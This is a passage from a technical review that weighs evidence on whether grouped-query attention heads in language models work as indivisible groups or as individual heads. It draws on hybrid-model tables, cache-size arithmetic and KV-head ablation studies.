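| Last quarter of each layer | 85.63 | 62.62 | 27.35 | 13.67 | 28.65 |
| Random within each layer | 87.07 | 65.33 | 27.70 | 17.37 | 27.91 |
| Most important in each layer | 91.13 | 65.22 | 35.10 | 15.97 | 31.93 |
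| Most important in the whole model | 98.70 | 81.73 | 38.35 | 25.93 | 31.70 |

The hybrid with intact groups did slightly worse on all four retrieval measures and slightly better on hard reasoning. If the two heads of a group depended on each other, keeping groups intact should have helped, so this is moderate evidence against treating the group as indivisible. The evidence is only moderate because the hybrids were trained further, which gave their heads time to adapt to new partners. Choosing heads by individual importance made a much larger difference than keeping groups intact. The comparison lacks a hybrid that keeps the most important groups.

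The cache size of the finished hybrid gives a rough idea of how the important heads are distributed. Hybrids that kept full attention in 25% of layers needed 25% of the original cache, but the one that kept it in 25% of heads needed 35%. This is probably because the two heads in a group share a cache, which must be kept in full if either head uses full attention. If so, both heads are selected in 15% of groups and only one in 20%, so more than half of the groups with a selected head are split. If heads were selected independently, those figures would be 6% and 38%, and the hybrid would need 44% of the original cache.

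Most of this apparent tendency to share groups could arise because the selected heads are concentrated in the deeper layers. If they all fell at random in half of the layers, half of the heads there would be selected, and the cache would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.38, of its full size. The clustering test therefore compares heads only within a layer.

Training models with different numbers of heads gives less direct evidence. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with many combinations of query heads and KV heads. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads. Both changes add the same number of parameters, because a query head adds a query matrix and an output slice, while a KV head adds a key matrix and a value matrix of the same size. Chen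 and colleagues cautiously suggest that being able to form more attention patterns may matter more than storing more information about each token.

The result counts against the strongest version of the group view, because an additional head should help little if the heads of a group merely repeated one another. Several heads might still lower the loss by working together on one job, so the result does not show that each head has a separate job that a researcher could name. Extra query heads, unlike extra KV heads, also increase the attention computation per token.

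Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model with 8 query heads and one KV head per layer, so each layer had a single group. They compared it with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used Llama 3's layout of 32 query heads and 8 KV heads. The single-group model scored 45.5% on common-sense questions and 96.9% on finding facts in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, while the other model scored 45.7% and 90.9%. If a group could have only one role, each layer of the single-group model would have only one attention role, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. However, that model's larger size may have made up for some lost variety.

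In *Grouped Query Experts*, Tripathi and Kumar (2026) built a model in which a small router picks, for each token, one of the two query heads in each of 8 groups. The model keeps all the keys and values. One further head is always active, so the model computes 9 query heads instead of 16. At 250 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, it averaged 56.04 on three benchmarks, compared with 55.86 for an ordinary GQA model. It also processed prompts of 4,000 tokens or more about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

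Skipping one of a group's two heads could be harmless either because the heads learn different jobs and the router picks the right one, or because both heads do the same job. To separate these explanations, Tripathi and Kumar would need a version that picks a head at random or always picks the first. In their closest variant, the router gets no direct signal from the language-modelling loss. This variant averaged 55.43, 0.43 points below the ordinary model, though it scored slightly higher on one of the three benchmarks. The full version also adds the always-active head and an extra output, so its gain over this variant does not measure the value of good routing alone.

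Unlike ordinary query heads, both heads in a group write through the same slice of the output matrix, because only one head per group is active, and they differ only in their query matrices. Tripathi and Kumar call their result a match rather than an improvement and say that it needs more training runs and larger models. The result shows that a model can be trained to use the heads of a group separately, but not that Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 does so without such training.

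### Evidence for the KV head

Some properties belong to the KV head by definition because they concern the stored keys and values before any query is applied to them. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* examines such properties in models that process images and text. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, 28 query heads per layer share 4 KV heads. The image comes before the text, so its keys and values do not depend on the question, and the researchers could study them as a fixed representation of the image.

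One study tested how much each KV head's image values reveal about the image. On a task that requires marking the object a phrase describes, the best values scored 64.8, compared with 59.6 for the image representation that enters the language model. All seven query heads in a group have access to this information, but that doesn't show that they use it, and another result from the study gives a reason for doubt. For 33.3% of all questions about art style, the model answered wrongly even though the image values contained the right answer.

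A second experiment comes closer to testing function. The researchers measured how much each KV head's image keys varied over 1,000 images. The heads fell into two clusters, and 42 of the 112 had keys that hardly changed from image to image. The researchers then stopped text tokens from attending to the image through these KV heads, in one part of the model at a time, and ran POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what an image contains.

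| Part of the model | KV heads blocked in LLaVA-OneVision | Query heads affected | LLaVA-OneVision score | Qwen2.5-VL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| First 8 layers | 20 | 140 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle 10 layers | 8 | 56 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Last 10 layers | 14 | 98 | 81.2 | 89.2 |

The counts are for LLaVA-OneVision only. In both models, blocking these keys seriously hurt performance in the early layers but improved the score in the late layers. As a control for the late layers, the researchers blocked the same number of KV heads whose keys did vary with the image, and the results were worse. A property of the shared keys thus predicted the effect of blocking a whole group's access to the image, which is the strongest evidence here for treating the KV head as a unit.

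Still, blocking each KV head cut off seven query heads at once, and the harm in the late layers might come from only one or two of them. Since each query head has its own scores, a follow-up could block the image for one at a time. If blocking most of the seven individually produced a small improvement, the shared keys would be the problem. If blocking a single query head produced nearly all the improvement, that head would be the problem, and blocking the KV head would only have helped locate it. The early and late results also involve different numbers of heads, so the 13-point drop partly reflects a larger intervention.

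### Converting between separate and shared keys

Converting an MHA model to GQA is another way to study the question, because researchers can vary which heads share keys and values while starting from the same weights. The simplest choice is to group neighbouring heads, but head numbers in an MHA model have no meaning, so this amounts to grouping at random. The alternative is to group heads whose keys or values are already similar.

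If grouping similar heads reliably gave better models, it would show that heads lose something when they share keys and values with dissimilar heads. This would support a modest version of the group view, in which heads in a group need compatible keys and values. It would not show that they need to do the same job, since each head keeps its own query matrix and output slice. Similarity measured after conversion would not show this either. In the vision transformers that Khan and colleagues converted in 2024, heads in a group had similar outputs only after they began sharing, so the grouping caused the similarity.

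Tan and colleagues made the opposite change to part of their hybrid, giving each linear-attention head its own keys and values. These started as copies of the shared ones and could diverge during training. The hybrid did not improve throughout, as it should have if sharing had been limiting these heads. Retrieval of one item rose from 76.07 to 79.97 at up to 32,000 tokens but fell from 60.89 to 54.27 at greater lengths. Hard reasoning rose from 26.98 to 29.66, and the other three measures changed by less than a point. Linear attention doesn't use keys and values the way ordinary attention does, so the heads of an unmodified Qwen3 model might respond differently.
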